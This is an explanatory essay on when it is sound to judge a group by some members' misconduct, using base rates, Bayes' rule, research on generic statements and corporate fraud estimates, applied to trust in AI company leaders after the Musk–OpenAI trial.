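# Judging a group by the misconduct of some of its members, and what this means for trust in AI company leaders

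## The inference from members to a group, and the ideas needed to judge it

People often judge a whole group by what a few of its members have done. For example, a town stops trusting its police after some officers take bribes, or a driver overcharged by two mechanics expects every mechanic to cheat. Logic textbooks list this inference among the fallacies, but people could hardly do without it, since most of what they believe about mechanics or police officers comes from meeting or reading about a few of them.

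A recent case comes from the artificial intelligence industry. In May 2026 a US jury ruled that Elon Musk had waited too long to sue OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The ruling followed 11 days in which each side accused the other of caring more about money than about the public, according to CTV News' *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. The day after the ruling, the news site Axios published a report headlined *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026). Almost all the evidence in the report came from OpenAI and Musk. It mentions Google DeepMind, a competing AI developer, only as the rival that OpenAI's founders had feared, and Anthropic, another competitor, only for having discussed a merger with OpenAI in 2023. A reader who accepts the headline may go further and distrust the head of some other AI company, even though the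 trial revealed nothing about that person.

### Two inferences, one up and one down

That reader has made two inferences. The first is generalising from some members to the group, as in "these executives schemed, so executives in this industry scheme". The second applies a claim about the group to one member, as in "executives in this industry scheme, so this one does". People tend to make both together, but either can fail while the other succeeds.

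Suppose a regulator picks 100 of a city's 1,000 insurance brokers by lot, audits them, and finds that 30 have falsified records. The regulator can soundly infer that probably about 300 of the 1,000 have done the same, give or take 90 or so. But a customer would be wrong to reason that brokers falsify records, so Ms Ortiz, who is a broker, must falsify hers, since 70 of the 100 audited brokers did not. The customer's inference is even worse if Ms Ortiz is one of the 70 whom the auditors cleared.

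Suppose a newspaper reader remembers three broker scandals and concludes that a third of all brokers are crooked, when the real share is 2%. He then meets a broker he knows nothing about and puts the chance that this one is crooked at one in three. His inference from the group to the member is sound, because with nothing else to go on, the share in the group is the best estimate for a member. His estimate for this broker is too high because he got the share wrong.

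### Base rates, individual evidence and reference classes

The *base rate* is the proportion of a group that has some property. *Individual evidence* is information about a particular person, such as what they did, said or wrote, and it can far outweigh the base rate. *Critical Thinking, Logic, and Argument*, a logic textbook from AU Press, gives the example of Pierre from Quebec. Someone who knows only that Pierre is from Quebec may well wonder whether he speaks English, but will stop wondering on learning that he is a professor of English literature.

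The group from which a base rate comes is called the *reference class*, and one person belongs to many such classes. The head of an AI company is also a chief executive, often a company founder, a rich person and a citizen of some country, and the share of people who lie for gain may differ in each of those classes. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) separates two versions of it. The metaphysical version is the question of which class gives a person's true probability of lying. Hájek thinks this question goes away because every probability is conditional. On this view, there is one probability of lying *given* that someone is a founder and another *given* that someone is a chief executive, but no single true probability apart from these. The epistemological version is the question of which of these probabilities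 to rely on when making a decision, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

The members of a narrower class resemble the person more closely, but the class contains fewer cases. So few people run the leading AI companies that one scandal greatly changes the base rate for that class.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the way to combine a base rate with individual evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule is:

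prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds come from the base rate. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds are the odds a person should give the claim after taking the evidence into account.

Suppose that 20 of a group of 100 executives have lied to their investors, so the prior odds that any one of them has lied are 1 to 4. Former colleagues accuse 12 of the 20 liars of lying, but also 8 of the 80 honest executives, because honest people make enemies too. An accusation is therefore six times as probable for a liar (60%) as for an honest executive (10%). Multiplying the prior odds by six gives 6 to 4, or a 60% chance that an accused executive lied. A direct count gives the same result, since 12 of the 20 accused executives are liars.

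The absence of an accuser is also evidence. Eight liars and 72 honest executives have no accuser, so the odds that an executive without one is a liar are 1 to 9, which lowers the chance from 20% to 10%. If accusers were just as common among honest executives as among liars, as they might be in an industry where executives often sue one another, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and even a damning accusation would leave the chance at 20%.

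The rule also applies when the claim is about a group instead of a person. In a large industry, some leader will turn out to be a liar whether most leaders lie or hardly any do. Finding one proven liar is therefore almost equally probable in either case, and should barely change anyone's view of the rest.

### The three qualities in trustworthiness

A base rate can be measured only for a definite property, and "cannot be trusted" combines several. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) reviews earlier research on trust between people at work and identifies three characteristics that make a person trustworthy: integrity, benevolence (or goodwill) and ability (or competence).

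Integrity means holding to principles that the person doing the trusting finds acceptable. Someone who always follows the principle of profit at any cost has no integrity in the eyes of a person who rejects that principle. Goodwill means wanting to do good to the person doing the trusting, apart from any profit motive. Competence means the skills that give someone influence in a particular domain, and it often doesn't carry over to other domains. A brilliant analyst, for example, may be the wrong person to call an important customer.

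Mayer and colleagues hold that the three qualities are related but separable, so each can vary independently of the others. Their example is a young employee looking for a mentor. One candidate is honest and knows the company well but has no attachment to the employee, who would be unwise to confess mistakes to someone likely to put the company first. Another means well but doesn't know whom in the company to tell what, and could ruin the employee's career while trying to help. They also describe a capable manager who is ruthless with everyone except one favourite. The favourite has plenty of evidence of the manager's goodwill but still has to wonder when the manager will treat her like everyone else.

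A person can have one of these qualities without the others because they rest on different things. Competence comes from training and experience. Goodwill is an attitude towards particular people, so a manager can have it for one employee and not for another. Integrity concerns principles that apply to everybody. All three are matters of degree. Mayer and colleagues define integrity and goodwill by how the trusting party perceives them, which suits a theory of why people trust. But whether someone *deserves* trust depends on the qualities themselves, and perceptions are only evidence of them.

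Misconduct by some members has to be of a particular kind to be evidence about the rest. After the trial, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI governance, asked Axios whether anybody believed that "love of humanity" was behind any of this, which is a doubt about goodwill. Musk's lawyer told the jury that several witnesses had questioned Altman's candour, which is a matter of integrity. Neither bears much on whether anyone at these companies is competent to make an AI system safe.

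### The names of the error

The faulty versions of these inferences have several names. In all of them, someone assumes without good reason that what is true of a member is true of the group, or the reverse, or that what is true of one member is true of another.

- *Hasty generalisation* is a step up from cases that are too few or too unusual. AU Press gives the example of large polls in Florida, California and Maine, in which 55% of people spend at least fourteen days a year near the ocean, and a pollster who concludes that 55% of Americans do. Polling more people in those states wouldn't help, because all three are on the coast.
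- *Sweeping generalisation* is a step down that ignores something known about the member. Poodles are popular dogs and Ditzy is a poodle, but Ditzy bites people.
- *Group attribution error* is the psychologists' name for taking one member's characteristics to be those of the group, even against contrary information. It differs from hasty generalisation in naming a habit of people, one that experimenters can measure, where the logicians' term names a flaw in an argument.
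- *Guilt by association* goes sideways, from one person or thing to another with some link to it.
- *Composition* goes from what is true of every member, taken singly, to the group as a body. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* has a team made up entirely of excellent researchers, which is a poor team because they can't work together.
- *Division* is the reverse, from the body to each member. An excellent investigative team may include people in supporting roles who are not excellent researchers, and have no need to be.

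Guilt by association is the hardest of these to identify, because guilt does sometimes transfer. In *An Introduction to the Study of Fallaciousness*, Tindale discusses a 2002 letter to *Scientific American* that dismissed Bjørn Lomborg's book *The Skeptical Environmentalist* by likening it to two sensational books of the 1970s, about alien visitors and the Bermuda Triangle. The letter also said that Cambridge University Press had tarnished itself by publishing Lomborg. Tindale asks for reasons to believe that the association exists and that it is of a kind that makes a transfer of guilt relevant. The letter gives neither for the likeness between the books. The publisher's link to Lomborg is real, but the writer had not shown that Lomborg was guilty of anything, so there was no guilt to transfer to the publisher. An executive who works in the same industry as a liar also has a real association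 with that person, but it may not be the relevant kind. Sharing an accountant, for example, would be much more relevant.

Composition and hasty generalisation look alike, but a large, representative sample can correct only a hasty generalisation. *Comparison of Fallacies*, a University of Arizona handout, gives the example of someone who knows, correctly, that the large majority of British people are orderly, and infers that a demonstration by 100,000 of them will be orderly. The inference is faulty because people behave differently in a crowd.

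This matters for a phrase like "a dishonest industry", which can mean that most people in the industry are dishonest or that the industry as a body misleads the public. Either can be true without the other. In an exercise in AU Press, each oil company is free to set its own petrol price, but it doesn't follow that they may all meet and fix a common one. Similarly, every company in an industry might describe its own product accurately while together they keep quiet about a risk that all the products share. Conversely, many leaders might lie if they could, but auditors and rivals keep what the public hears fairly accurate. Evidence about the characters of a few leaders bears on the claim about people, but it bears on the claim about the industry only when combined with an account of how the companies act together.

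### When generalising is sound

Generalising from members to a group is sometimes sound. Macmillan's *Distinguishing between reasonable and fallacious argumentative tactics*, from a writing handbook, treats most fallacies as misuses of legitimate strategies. Its example of a good generalisation is a cook judging the saltiness of a bowl of soup from one spoonful. That tiny sample is enough because the soup is well mixed and the cook didn't go looking for a salty spoonful. The members of a group may differ much more from one another, and the ones used to judge it may have been picked because of their misconduct.

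Gabbay and Woods (2009), in *Fallacies as Cognitive Virtues*, go further and deny that hasty generalisation is normally a mistake. They consider it an error for someone whose goal demands scientific accuracy, such as a member of a drug assessment team at Health Canada, who has the necessary time, money and data. Ordinary people lack these resources and have less demanding goals. For them, quick generalisations are "cheap, irresistible and typically accurate enough to fulfil our interests". If this were false, Gabbay and Woods argue, people would be so wrong about the world that they could hardly have survived. They add that these generalisations are often generic statements, such as "politicians lie", which specify no quantity. One honest politician doesn't refute "politicians lie", so the speaker can allow the exception and keep the rule, which saves effort.

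This is persuasive as an account of everyday life. Someone who decides after two bites that the neighbour's dogs are dangerous has done well, and if the decision was wrong, the dogs' behaviour will soon show it. But the defence depends on that correction. Gabbay and Woods themselves say that one advantage individuals have over institutions is that they respond quickly to feedback and can correct an error before it does much harm. A generalisation about people one never deals with gets no such feedback. The generic form saves effort by tolerating exceptions, but that tolerance also lets a false belief survive any number of them. Most readers who come to distrust the heads of AI companies after a trial will never meet one, so their own experience is unlikely to correct them if they are wrong about the others.

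## State the claim about the group and count the cases

A belief about distant people has to be tested on purpose to find out whether it is true. The first step is to state the belief precisely, because most of what people say about groups is too vague to test.

### Five claims in one sentence

Someone who says that a city's insurance brokers are crooked may mean at least five different things. In the table, "crooked" means that a broker falsifies records.

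| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some brokers do it | One proven case | A check of every broker that finds no case |
| Most brokers do it | A full count, or a random sample large enough to show a share above half | A count or sample that shows a share below half |
| All brokers do it | A check of every broker | One honest broker |
| Brokers do it more than people in similar work | Rates for both groups, from equally thorough checks | An equal or higher rate in the other group |
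| Brokers do it together, as one body | Signs of joint conduct, such as an agreement or a common policy | Signs that each broker decided alone |

The regulator audited 100 randomly chosen brokers and found that 30 had falsified records. This shows that some brokers, but fewer than half, falsify records. We can't tell from the audit whether brokers are worse than estate agents, because nobody audited estate agents.

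"Most brokers do this" doesn't imply "brokers do this more than other people", or the reverse, though people often confuse the two claims. If 2% of brokers and 1% of estate agents falsify records, brokers are twice as likely to do it, but 98% of them don't. And if most brokers have at some time lied about why they were late for a meeting, most estate agents presumably have too.

The claim about a body needs a different kind of evidence. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) mentions the case of the auction house Sotheby's, which the US Department of Justice indicted for price fixing. Sotheby's had a pricing arrangement with its rival Christie's, and to prove a case like this, an investigator has to find the arrangement.

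A claim about "most" members of a group is still vague until the speaker specifies the offence, who counts as a member, and the period. For example, "most brokers falsify records" could include or exclude trainees, and it could mean that most have done so at some point or that most did so last year.

### What people hear in a generic statement

In ordinary talk people rarely specify any of this. They say "brokers are crooked", and no particular share of members makes such a generic statement true. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) give the standard examples in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*. "Ducks lay eggs" seems true and "ducks are female" does not, although there are more female ducks than egg-laying ones. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" seems true although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it. "Germans are right-handed", an example from *Differentiation and Generic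 Sentences*, seems false although most Germans are right-handed.

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argued in 2008 that danger explains cases like the mosquitoes. On her account, people more readily attribute a property to a whole kind when the property is alarming, even if it is rare, and they have good reason to. A swimmer who sees one shark attack a person and concludes that sharks attack people will miss a few swims if the conclusion is too broad, but waiting for a larger sample could lead to a serious injury.

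The reasoning suits sharks better than brokers. Cella and colleagues cite work from 2013 in which people took sentences like "ticks carry Lyme disease" to describe a disposition. All ticks can carry the disease, even if few do at any one time, so one infected tick is a fair warning about others. Applying this reasoning to brokers assumes that they share a comparable disposition to falsify records, which they may not. A false alarm also harms honest brokers, who lose customers, whereas sharks lose nothing when swimmers avoid them.

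In 2010 the psychologists Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman measured how much evidence people need to accept a generic statement, and how much they infer from one. They invented animals so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge, and randomly assigned each participant to one of two tasks. Some read a generic statement, such as "lorches have purple feathers", and estimated what percentage of lorches have them. Others were told that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of lorches have purple feathers, and judged whether the generic statement was true or false. Cella and colleagues report that the first group's estimates averaged about 95%, while the percentage at which the second group accepted the statement averaged about 70%.

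That 70% is the average of all the levels at which a participant answered "true", not the lowest level they accepted. Someone who accepted the sentence at every level would score 50%, and someone who accepted it from 50% upwards would score 70%. Some participants accepted it when only 10% or 30% of the animals had the property. When the sentence began with "most" ("most morseths have silver fur"), the gap between the two tasks disappeared. Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) found the gap in children as well as adults.

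A generic statement can exaggerate without anybody lying. A columnist who knows that 30% of a city's brokers falsified records may sincerely write that "brokers falsify records." A reader who knows nothing else about brokers may take this to mean that nearly all of them do.

Lorches are animals, and there was reason to expect a smaller gap for human groups, because people think of human groups as more varied than animal species. Cella and colleagues tested this in four preregistered studies with 665 American adults, using invented peoples and animals. For sentences about neutral properties, such as having large tonsils or sleeping under trees, the gap was as large for peoples as for animals. In a side study without generic statements, participants learned that three members of a group had a property and estimated how widely the others shared it. They were more cautious about peoples than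 about animals, but this caution had no visible effect on estimates when the information came as a generic statement.

These were strangers on an imaginary island, and a reader who already knows a dozen brokers would probably not infer 95% from a headline. But to most readers, the leaders of distant companies are more like those strangers than like people they know.

The evidence for Leslie's point about danger is weaker. Cimpian and colleagues found that people accepted generics about dangerous or distinctive properties of animals more readily than neutral ones. But when Cella and colleagues separated danger from distinctiveness and matched sentence length, they found no such effect for animals or for peoples who, say, "hunt strangers". They found none with the 2010 items either. Participants also estimated that a lower percentage of the group had the property when the generic was alarming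 than when it was neutral. Cella and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people have learned from sentences like "sharks attack swimmers" that such things are rare.

Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, did find an effect of danger in three preregistered experiments, all with animals. In the first, 329 participants looked at pairs of pictures, each showing 25 animals of one species from one of two islands, with a red cross on those that had a dangerous trait. They then rated whether a generic about each island's animals was assertable. Danger raised the ratings, but by less than earlier work had suggested. An older experiment, described in *Generalizing About Striking Properties*, is consistent with this. Adults accepted 77% of generics like "sharks attack people", against 96% of those like "tigers have stripes".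 The 77% is still high, given that 99 sharks in 100 may never attack anyone. For human groups, the experiments support at most the claim that people accept generics on little evidence, whether or not the property is alarming.

*Generics and Alternatives* reads generics more charitably, as comparisons. The more probable a property is in a group than in the other groups that come to mind, the more assertable the generic is. On this reading, "brokers are crooked" could be fair if 3% of brokers and 1% of everyone else falsify records. A listener who then assumes that nearly all brokers do so overestimates the share by a factor of about 30. The remedy is to ask the speaker "how many?" and "compared with whom?".

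### How the cases came to notice

People asked how many members of a group have done something wrong usually answer with examples. "Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers", a 2015 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, begins as an exposé of cardiologists. One in Maryland performed more than 500 dangerous and unnecessary operations for the money, and eleven in Kentucky did much the same. The head of cardiology at Yale lost his post over sexual harassment. A cardiologist on Long Island hired a hitman to kill a rival. The list continues for several paragraphs, with different people in each example.

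Alexander then admits that he chose cardiologists more or less at random and knows of no evidence that they are less ethical than any other profession. Readers who had begun to suspect that cardiology had a misconduct problem were relying on a list of cases that a motivated writer could compile about almost any large group.

Alexander credits the idea to Alyssa Vance, who named it the *Chinese robber fallacy*. Someone who dislikes Chinese people can find a story about a Chinese robber and present it as a social problem. Because the supply of such stories is practically unlimited, the usual reply that one example proves nothing about a group misses the point. In the passage that Econlib (2015) reprints, he supposes that one in a thousand of more than a billion Chinese people is a robber, which makes a million robbers. He estimates that someone could recite a crime every ten seconds, twelve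 hours a day, for four months, though a million crimes at that pace would take nearly eight. The listener would still have no reason to think Chinese people more likely to rob than anyone else.

Collecting more cases of misconduct does not help us judge the group, just as polling more people in coastal states would not show what the whole country thinks. Every case is subject to a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because some cases are noticed more readily than others. For example, people compile lists of cardiologists who committed misconduct but not of those who had an uneventful year.

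Suppose a profession has 30,000 members. If 0.1% of them commit some kind of misconduct, there are 30 cases, and if 1% do, there are 300. A reporter who wants ten stories can find ten at either rate. The ten stories are almost equally probable under both rates, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the article should not change a reader's odds between them. The stories do prove that some members misbehave, and they may show how the misbehaviour works and who failed to stop it.

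Now suppose that someone picks ten members at random and finds three of them guilty. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance of exactly three guilty members in ten would be about 1 in 8 million. If it were 1%, the chance would be about 1 in 9,000. The result is more than 900 times as likely at the higher rate, but both rates are hard to believe, since a rate of 30% would produce three in ten about 27% of the time. A reader learns far more about the rate from three cases found this way than from ten found by a reporter. But three guilty in a sample of ten is compatible with true rates from about 7% to about 65%, so the reader still can't tell whether *most* members are guilty.

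A reporter's search can provide some evidence about the rate. Ten cases take longer to find if only 30 exist than if 300 do, so it would help readers to know how long the search took or how many names the disciplinary register holds. Articles seldom include this, and a list of ten looks the same in both situations.

Group size also matters. The likelihood ratio fell to about 1 because a group of 30,000 was bound to contain ten cases. In a small group even one case is far from certain, so it carries more information. The next table gives the chance that a group contains at least one case, assuming that members misbehave independently and that every case becomes known.

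| Members in the group | Chance of at least one case if the rate is 0.1% | Chance if the rate is 1% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 8.8 |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | 3.7 |
| 3,000 | 95% | almost 100% | 1.05 |
| 30,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.00 |

One scandal among 30 people is therefore evidence that the group has the higher rate, but it has to be weighed against the prior odds, which may be low if the scandal is the only reason anyone is looking at the group. Suppose there are 1,000 professions with 30 members each. Ten have a misconduct rate of 1%, and the other 990 have a rate of 0.1%. On average, between two and three of the ten high-rate professions will have at least one case, and so will about 29 of the others. If a reader first hears of a profession through its scandal, the chance that it is one of the ten is about 8%, which is still small but up from 1%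 before the scandal.

### Finding a denominator

Turning a count of cases into a rate requires dividing it by the number of people who could have been cases. Alexander illustrates this with police brutality. He asks readers to suppose that they have heard a certain number of terrible stories and that the United States has about 100,000 police officers, and to judge how bad the problem is. Then he tells them he had lied about the number of officers and there are 500,000, which makes the rate a fifth of what they had supposed. He adds that there may be ten million, which would make it a hundredth. He doesn't give the true figure and tells readers to look it up. He suspects that most people with a firm opinion about how common police brutality is could not say how many officers there are.

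The economist Bryan Caplan, commenting on the essay, applied the same division to murder. Roughly 400,000 murders happen worldwide each year, or more than 1,000 a day, so a global broadcaster could lead with a new murder every evening whether murders were rising or falling.

Dividing known cases by the number of members corrects for a reporter's selection, but it introduces an error in the opposite direction, because some offenders never become known cases. For corporate fraud, Dyck and colleagues set out to estimate how many. Their starting point is a rule of probability:

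share of firms committing fraud = share of firms committing fraud that comes to light ÷ share of frauds that come to light

Researchers can count the frauds that have been found, but the total is hard to get because it includes frauds that nobody has found. Dyck and colleagues estimated it using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies until late 2001, when the scandal at one of its clients, the energy company Enron, destroyed it. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to scrutinize what Andersen had approved. Journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were also looking for similar scandals.

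The method assumes that before the scandal Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny afterwards exposed all the fraud those clients had committed. If both assumptions hold, the share of frauds that come to light in normal times is the rate at which frauds surfaced in other companies divided by the rate at which they surfaced among Andersen's former clients.

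Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other firms, each with more than $750 million in assets. They looked at frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and surfaced by the end of 2003. Restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts, surfaced about three times as often among the former Andersen clients. The estimated share that normally comes to light was 34% for restatements, 29% for frauds that auditors exposed, 47% for securities fraud in general, and 52% for misconduct that led to enforcement notices from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. Their best estimate, based on the two kinds that a new auditor is most likely to find, is that a third of frauds come to light (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%).

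The first assumption held up well, though it sounds doubtful given how Andersen ended. Andersen's clients were not significantly worse than other companies on any of eight measures of fraud or its warning signs for 1998 to 2000. In 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, frauds surfaced at similar rates in both groups, as one would expect if the earlier difference came from scrutiny rather than the clients' character.

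The second assumption is almost certainly false, as Dyck and colleagues acknowledge, because some frauds will have escaped even the new auditors. If so, less than a third of frauds come to light and the true amount of fraud is higher than they calculate, so they present their figures as a lower bound. This holds only if the additional cases are real. If nervous auditors and eager lawyers also produced more unfounded allegations against Andersen's former clients, the estimate would be too high. Dyck and colleagues excluded lawsuits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Some of the numbers behind the estimate are also small, with only 21 frauds exposed by auditors in the whole sample.

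Dividing the observed rates by a third gives the share of large firms engaged in each kind of misconduct in an average year between 1998 and 2005:

| Kind of misconduct | Came to light | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Misconduct that led to a regulator's enforcement notice | 2.6% | 8% |
| Alleged securities fraud of any kind | 3.4% | 10% |
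| Misstated accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 13.5% | 41% |

Dyck and colleagues' main estimate is 10%, with an interval from 7% to 14%. It assumes that securities fraud is detected at the same rate as the kinds of fraud that auditors are good at finding. With the 47% detection rate that they estimated for securities fraud itself, the figure would be about 7%. Each of these frauds is also an allegation that ended in a settlement. Only a court could have established intent, which the law requires for fraud, and companies avoid a verdict partly because directors' insurance does not cover executives whom a court convicts.

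Other methods give figures of the same order or higher. Dichev and colleagues surveyed 169 chief financial officers of public companies, whose answers suggested that 18% of firms manage their earnings to misrepresent performance. Another team found that at 12% of firms between 1996 and 2005, chief executives or directors had received stock options on the day of the month when the share price was lowest, which is hard to explain by chance. The highest figure comes from a model by Zakolyukina, which implies that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts in some way and that only 6% of the manipulation comes to light. The estimates differ mostly because they count different things. The claim "large companies cook the books" is true of a small minority if it means serious fraud that an auditor would expose, and of nearly half if it means any misstatement worse than a clerical error.

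The choice of period can affect the count as much as the choice of offence. The 10% refers to an average year, and the alleged securities frauds in the sample lasted about two years each. If no company offended twice, a steady 10% would add up to roughly half of all large companies over ten years. If the same companies kept offending, the share would stay near 10%. A critic who says that most big companies have committed fraud in the past decade could therefore be right, and so could a defender who says that nine in ten are not committing it this year.

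None of this gives the rate of fraud among executives, because a fraud may involve a company's finance director and two subordinates while the rest of the board knows nothing. If a typical firm had ten senior executives and each fraud involved two of them, fraud at 10% of firms in an average year would involve 2% of senior executives.

People who judge companies by the scandals that come to mind will probably think fraud is more common than it is, but they would put it at about a third of its true level if they counted only settled cases. In the profession of 30,000, if one offender in three comes to light, 30 known cases mean about 90 offenders, or 0.3%. That is three times the 0.1% found by counting known cases, but still far from "most" of the profession.

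### Finding a comparison group

To show that a group is worse than others, one needs the others' rate of misconduct as well as its own, and both rates have to come from equally thorough searches. Among firms that Andersen had not audited, about 2% of the large ones and 0.5% of the small ones faced a securities class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many shareholders, over a fraud that surfaced in the two years after Enron. The rate for large companies is four times as high, but Dyck and colleagues estimate that only 29% of securities fraud at small companies comes to light, against 47% at large ones, probably because a small company can't pay enough to interest the lawyers. Dividing each rate by the share of fraud detected gives about 4.3% for large companies and 1.7% for small ones, a ratio of about two and a half.

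The comparison also has to cover the same years for both groups. By the same estimates, about 9% of large companies were committing securities fraud in 1998 and 1999, nearly 15% in 2000 and 2001, and 7% in 2004. If one industry's figure came from 2000 or 2001 and another's from 2004, the first might look twice as dishonest even if the only difference was the date.

Comparisons between professions are harder still, because scrutiny varies so much. A profession with a strict inspectorate and a public register will have more known offenders than an equally dishonest one that nobody inspects. A profession whose members are famous will also have more known offenders, because reporters and rivals' lawyers have more reason to look into them.

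## Work out how much one member's conduct says about the others

Most people who judge a group have only one or two proven cases, with no random audit or denominator. How much they can infer from those cases about the other members depends on how alike the members are. In 1843 the English philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to establish a general rule, while in other matters a huge number of instances, without one known exception, do very little to establish it. A chemist who has measured the melting point of one pure sample of a new compound knows the melting point of every other pure sample, but a traveller who has met 200 friendly Norwegians and no unfriendly ones still doesn't know that all Norwegians are friendly.

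The answer to Mill's question depends mostly on what we already know about how much the members of a kind vary. The chemist knows that pure samples of a compound melt at the same temperature, and the traveller knows that people in any country differ in friendliness. Someone who has just read about a crooked broker has to ask whether brokers are all about equally honest, or whether they differ in honesty as Norwegians differ in friendliness.

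### What students inferred from one case and from twenty

Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, tested whether ordinary people take this into account. They asked 46 University of Michigan students, most of whom had never taken a statistics course, to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island. The explorer meets a blue bird called a shreeble, which nests in a eucalyptus tree, and an obese, brown-skinned man from a tribe called the Barratos. The expedition's physicist also identifies a rare element, floridium, which burns with a green flame and conducts electricity. The students estimated what percentage of all shreebles are blue, what percentage of Barratos men are obese, and so on, and gave a reason for each estimate. Different students read about one, three or 20 examples of each kind, and every example had the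 property in question.

The table shows how many students explained their estimate by saying the kind is uniform in that respect, how many said it varies, and the average estimate of all the students, regardless of how many examples they had read about. Most of the other students just restated their guess.

| Property | Said the kind is uniform | Said the kind varies | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
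| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 | 8 | 94% |
| Floridium burns with a green flame | 31 | 6 | 94% |
| Barratos men are brown | 31 | 8 | 94% |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus trees | 8 | 19 | 84% |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 | 22 | 81% |
| Barratos men are obese | 5 | 31 | 58% |

The most common estimate was 100% for both properties of floridium and for the skin colour of the Barratos, even among students who had read about a single example. Students generalised more confidently from one piece of floridium than from 20 blue shreebles or 20 obese men. Extra examples clearly raised the estimates only for obesity, and the small rise for the birds' colour could have been chance (p = 0.11). Ten students complained that they had too few examples, nine of them about the birds or obesity, where most students expected variation.

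As one would expect, the students' estimates also varied with how uniform they thought the Barratos were. On obesity, the five who thought them uniform estimated 79% on average, and the 31 who thought them varied estimated 53%. This is weaker evidence than the rest, because the students wrote their reasons after making their estimates and may have chosen reasons to fit.

The Barratos appear in the table twice, near the top and at the bottom. The same students treated the tribe as uniform in skin colour but varied in weight, so a group is uniform or varied only with respect to a particular property. David Hume made a similar point in 1748, when he observed that eggs look as alike as anything can, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. Insurance brokers hold the same licence, use the same forms and may dress alike, but we can't tell from this whether they are alike in falsifying records.

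People can also be wrong about how uniform a group is. In 1980 the psychologists Quattrone and Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers videos of a young man making a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music. They asked the students how 100 other men in the same experiment had chosen. Students put more weight on the one man's choice when they believed he came from the other university. Quattrone and Jones suggested that people know from experience how much the members of their own group differ, but are free to imagine that outsiders are much the same.

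Nisbett and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 Michigan students, half of whom watched men supposedly from Michigan and half from Ohio State. The gap between the two universities was about as large as before, but with this smaller sample it fell just short of statistical significance. Before the videos, half of the students had also listed the university's ten most common subjects of study and its most common ethnic and religious backgrounds. Those students generalised more from the man they saw, because the list reminded them how similar most of the university's students were, even though it gave them no new information. A reader who knows an industry only from the outside is therefore likely to think its members more alike than they are, and an article that dwells on what they have in common will strengthen that impression.

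### The formula for two members

The *correlation between members*, r, measures how alike two members are. It is 0 if knowing one member's conduct gives no information about the other's, and 1 if it makes the other's certain. The base rate, m, is the chance that each of the two is guilty before anyone has learned anything about either.

If the two were unrelated, the chance that both are guilty would be m × m. A correlation raises this chance. For a property that a person either has or lacks, r is by definition the amount by which the chance of both exceeds m × m, divided by m(1 − m), which is the variance of such a property. Rearranging gives:

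chance that both are guilty = m² + r × m(1 − m)

To get the chance that the second member is guilty *given* that the first is, divide by the chance that the first is guilty, which is m:

chance that the second is guilty, given that the first is = m + r(1 − m)

Learning that one member is guilty moves the chance that a second member is guilty a fraction r of the way from the base rate, m, to certainty. With a base rate of 10%, that chance rises to about 11% if r = 0.01, about 18% if r = 0.09, and 55% if r = 0.5.

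Counting pairs gives the same answer. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of members, with m = 10% and r = 0.5. Both members are guilty in 55 pairs, only the first in 45, only the second in 45, and neither in 855. The first member is guilty in 100 pairs, and in 55 of those the second is guilty too. If members' conduct were unrelated, the second would be guilty in 10 of those 100 pairs.

An honest member is also evidence about the others, but much weaker evidence when guilt is rare. If the first member is innocent, the chance that the second is guilty falls from m to m(1 − r). With m = 10% and r = 0.5, it falls by 5 points, to 5%, whereas a guilty first member would raise it by 45 points. Finding the first member innocent changes the estimate less because people already expected it.

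### Why r acts like a record of earlier cases

The formula covers one case, so for three cases or 20 we need a model of why members resemble one another. The simplest model is that they share a rate of guilt that nobody knows. A guilty member is a sign that the rate is high, which makes the next member more likely to be guilty. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about the rate with a *beta distribution*, which spreads belief over all the rates from 0% to 100%.

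A beta distribution works like an imaginary record of 1/r − 1 members already examined. With r = 0.09 and a base rate of 10%, the record has about ten members, one of them guilty. Finding a real guilty member makes it two in 11, or 18%. With r = 0.01 and the same base rate, the record has 99 members, about ten of them guilty, so one more hardly changes the estimate. With r = 0.5, it has a single member who counts as one-tenth guilty, and adding a real guilty member gives 1.1 out of 2, or 55%.

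Each further member examined is added to the record in the same way. The table below gives the chance that the next member is guilty after one, three or 20 randomly chosen members have all turned out guilty. Nisbett and colleagues used these same numbers of examples.

| Correlation between members | After 1 guilty member | After 3 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11% | 13% | 25% |
| 0.09 | 18% | 31% | 70% |
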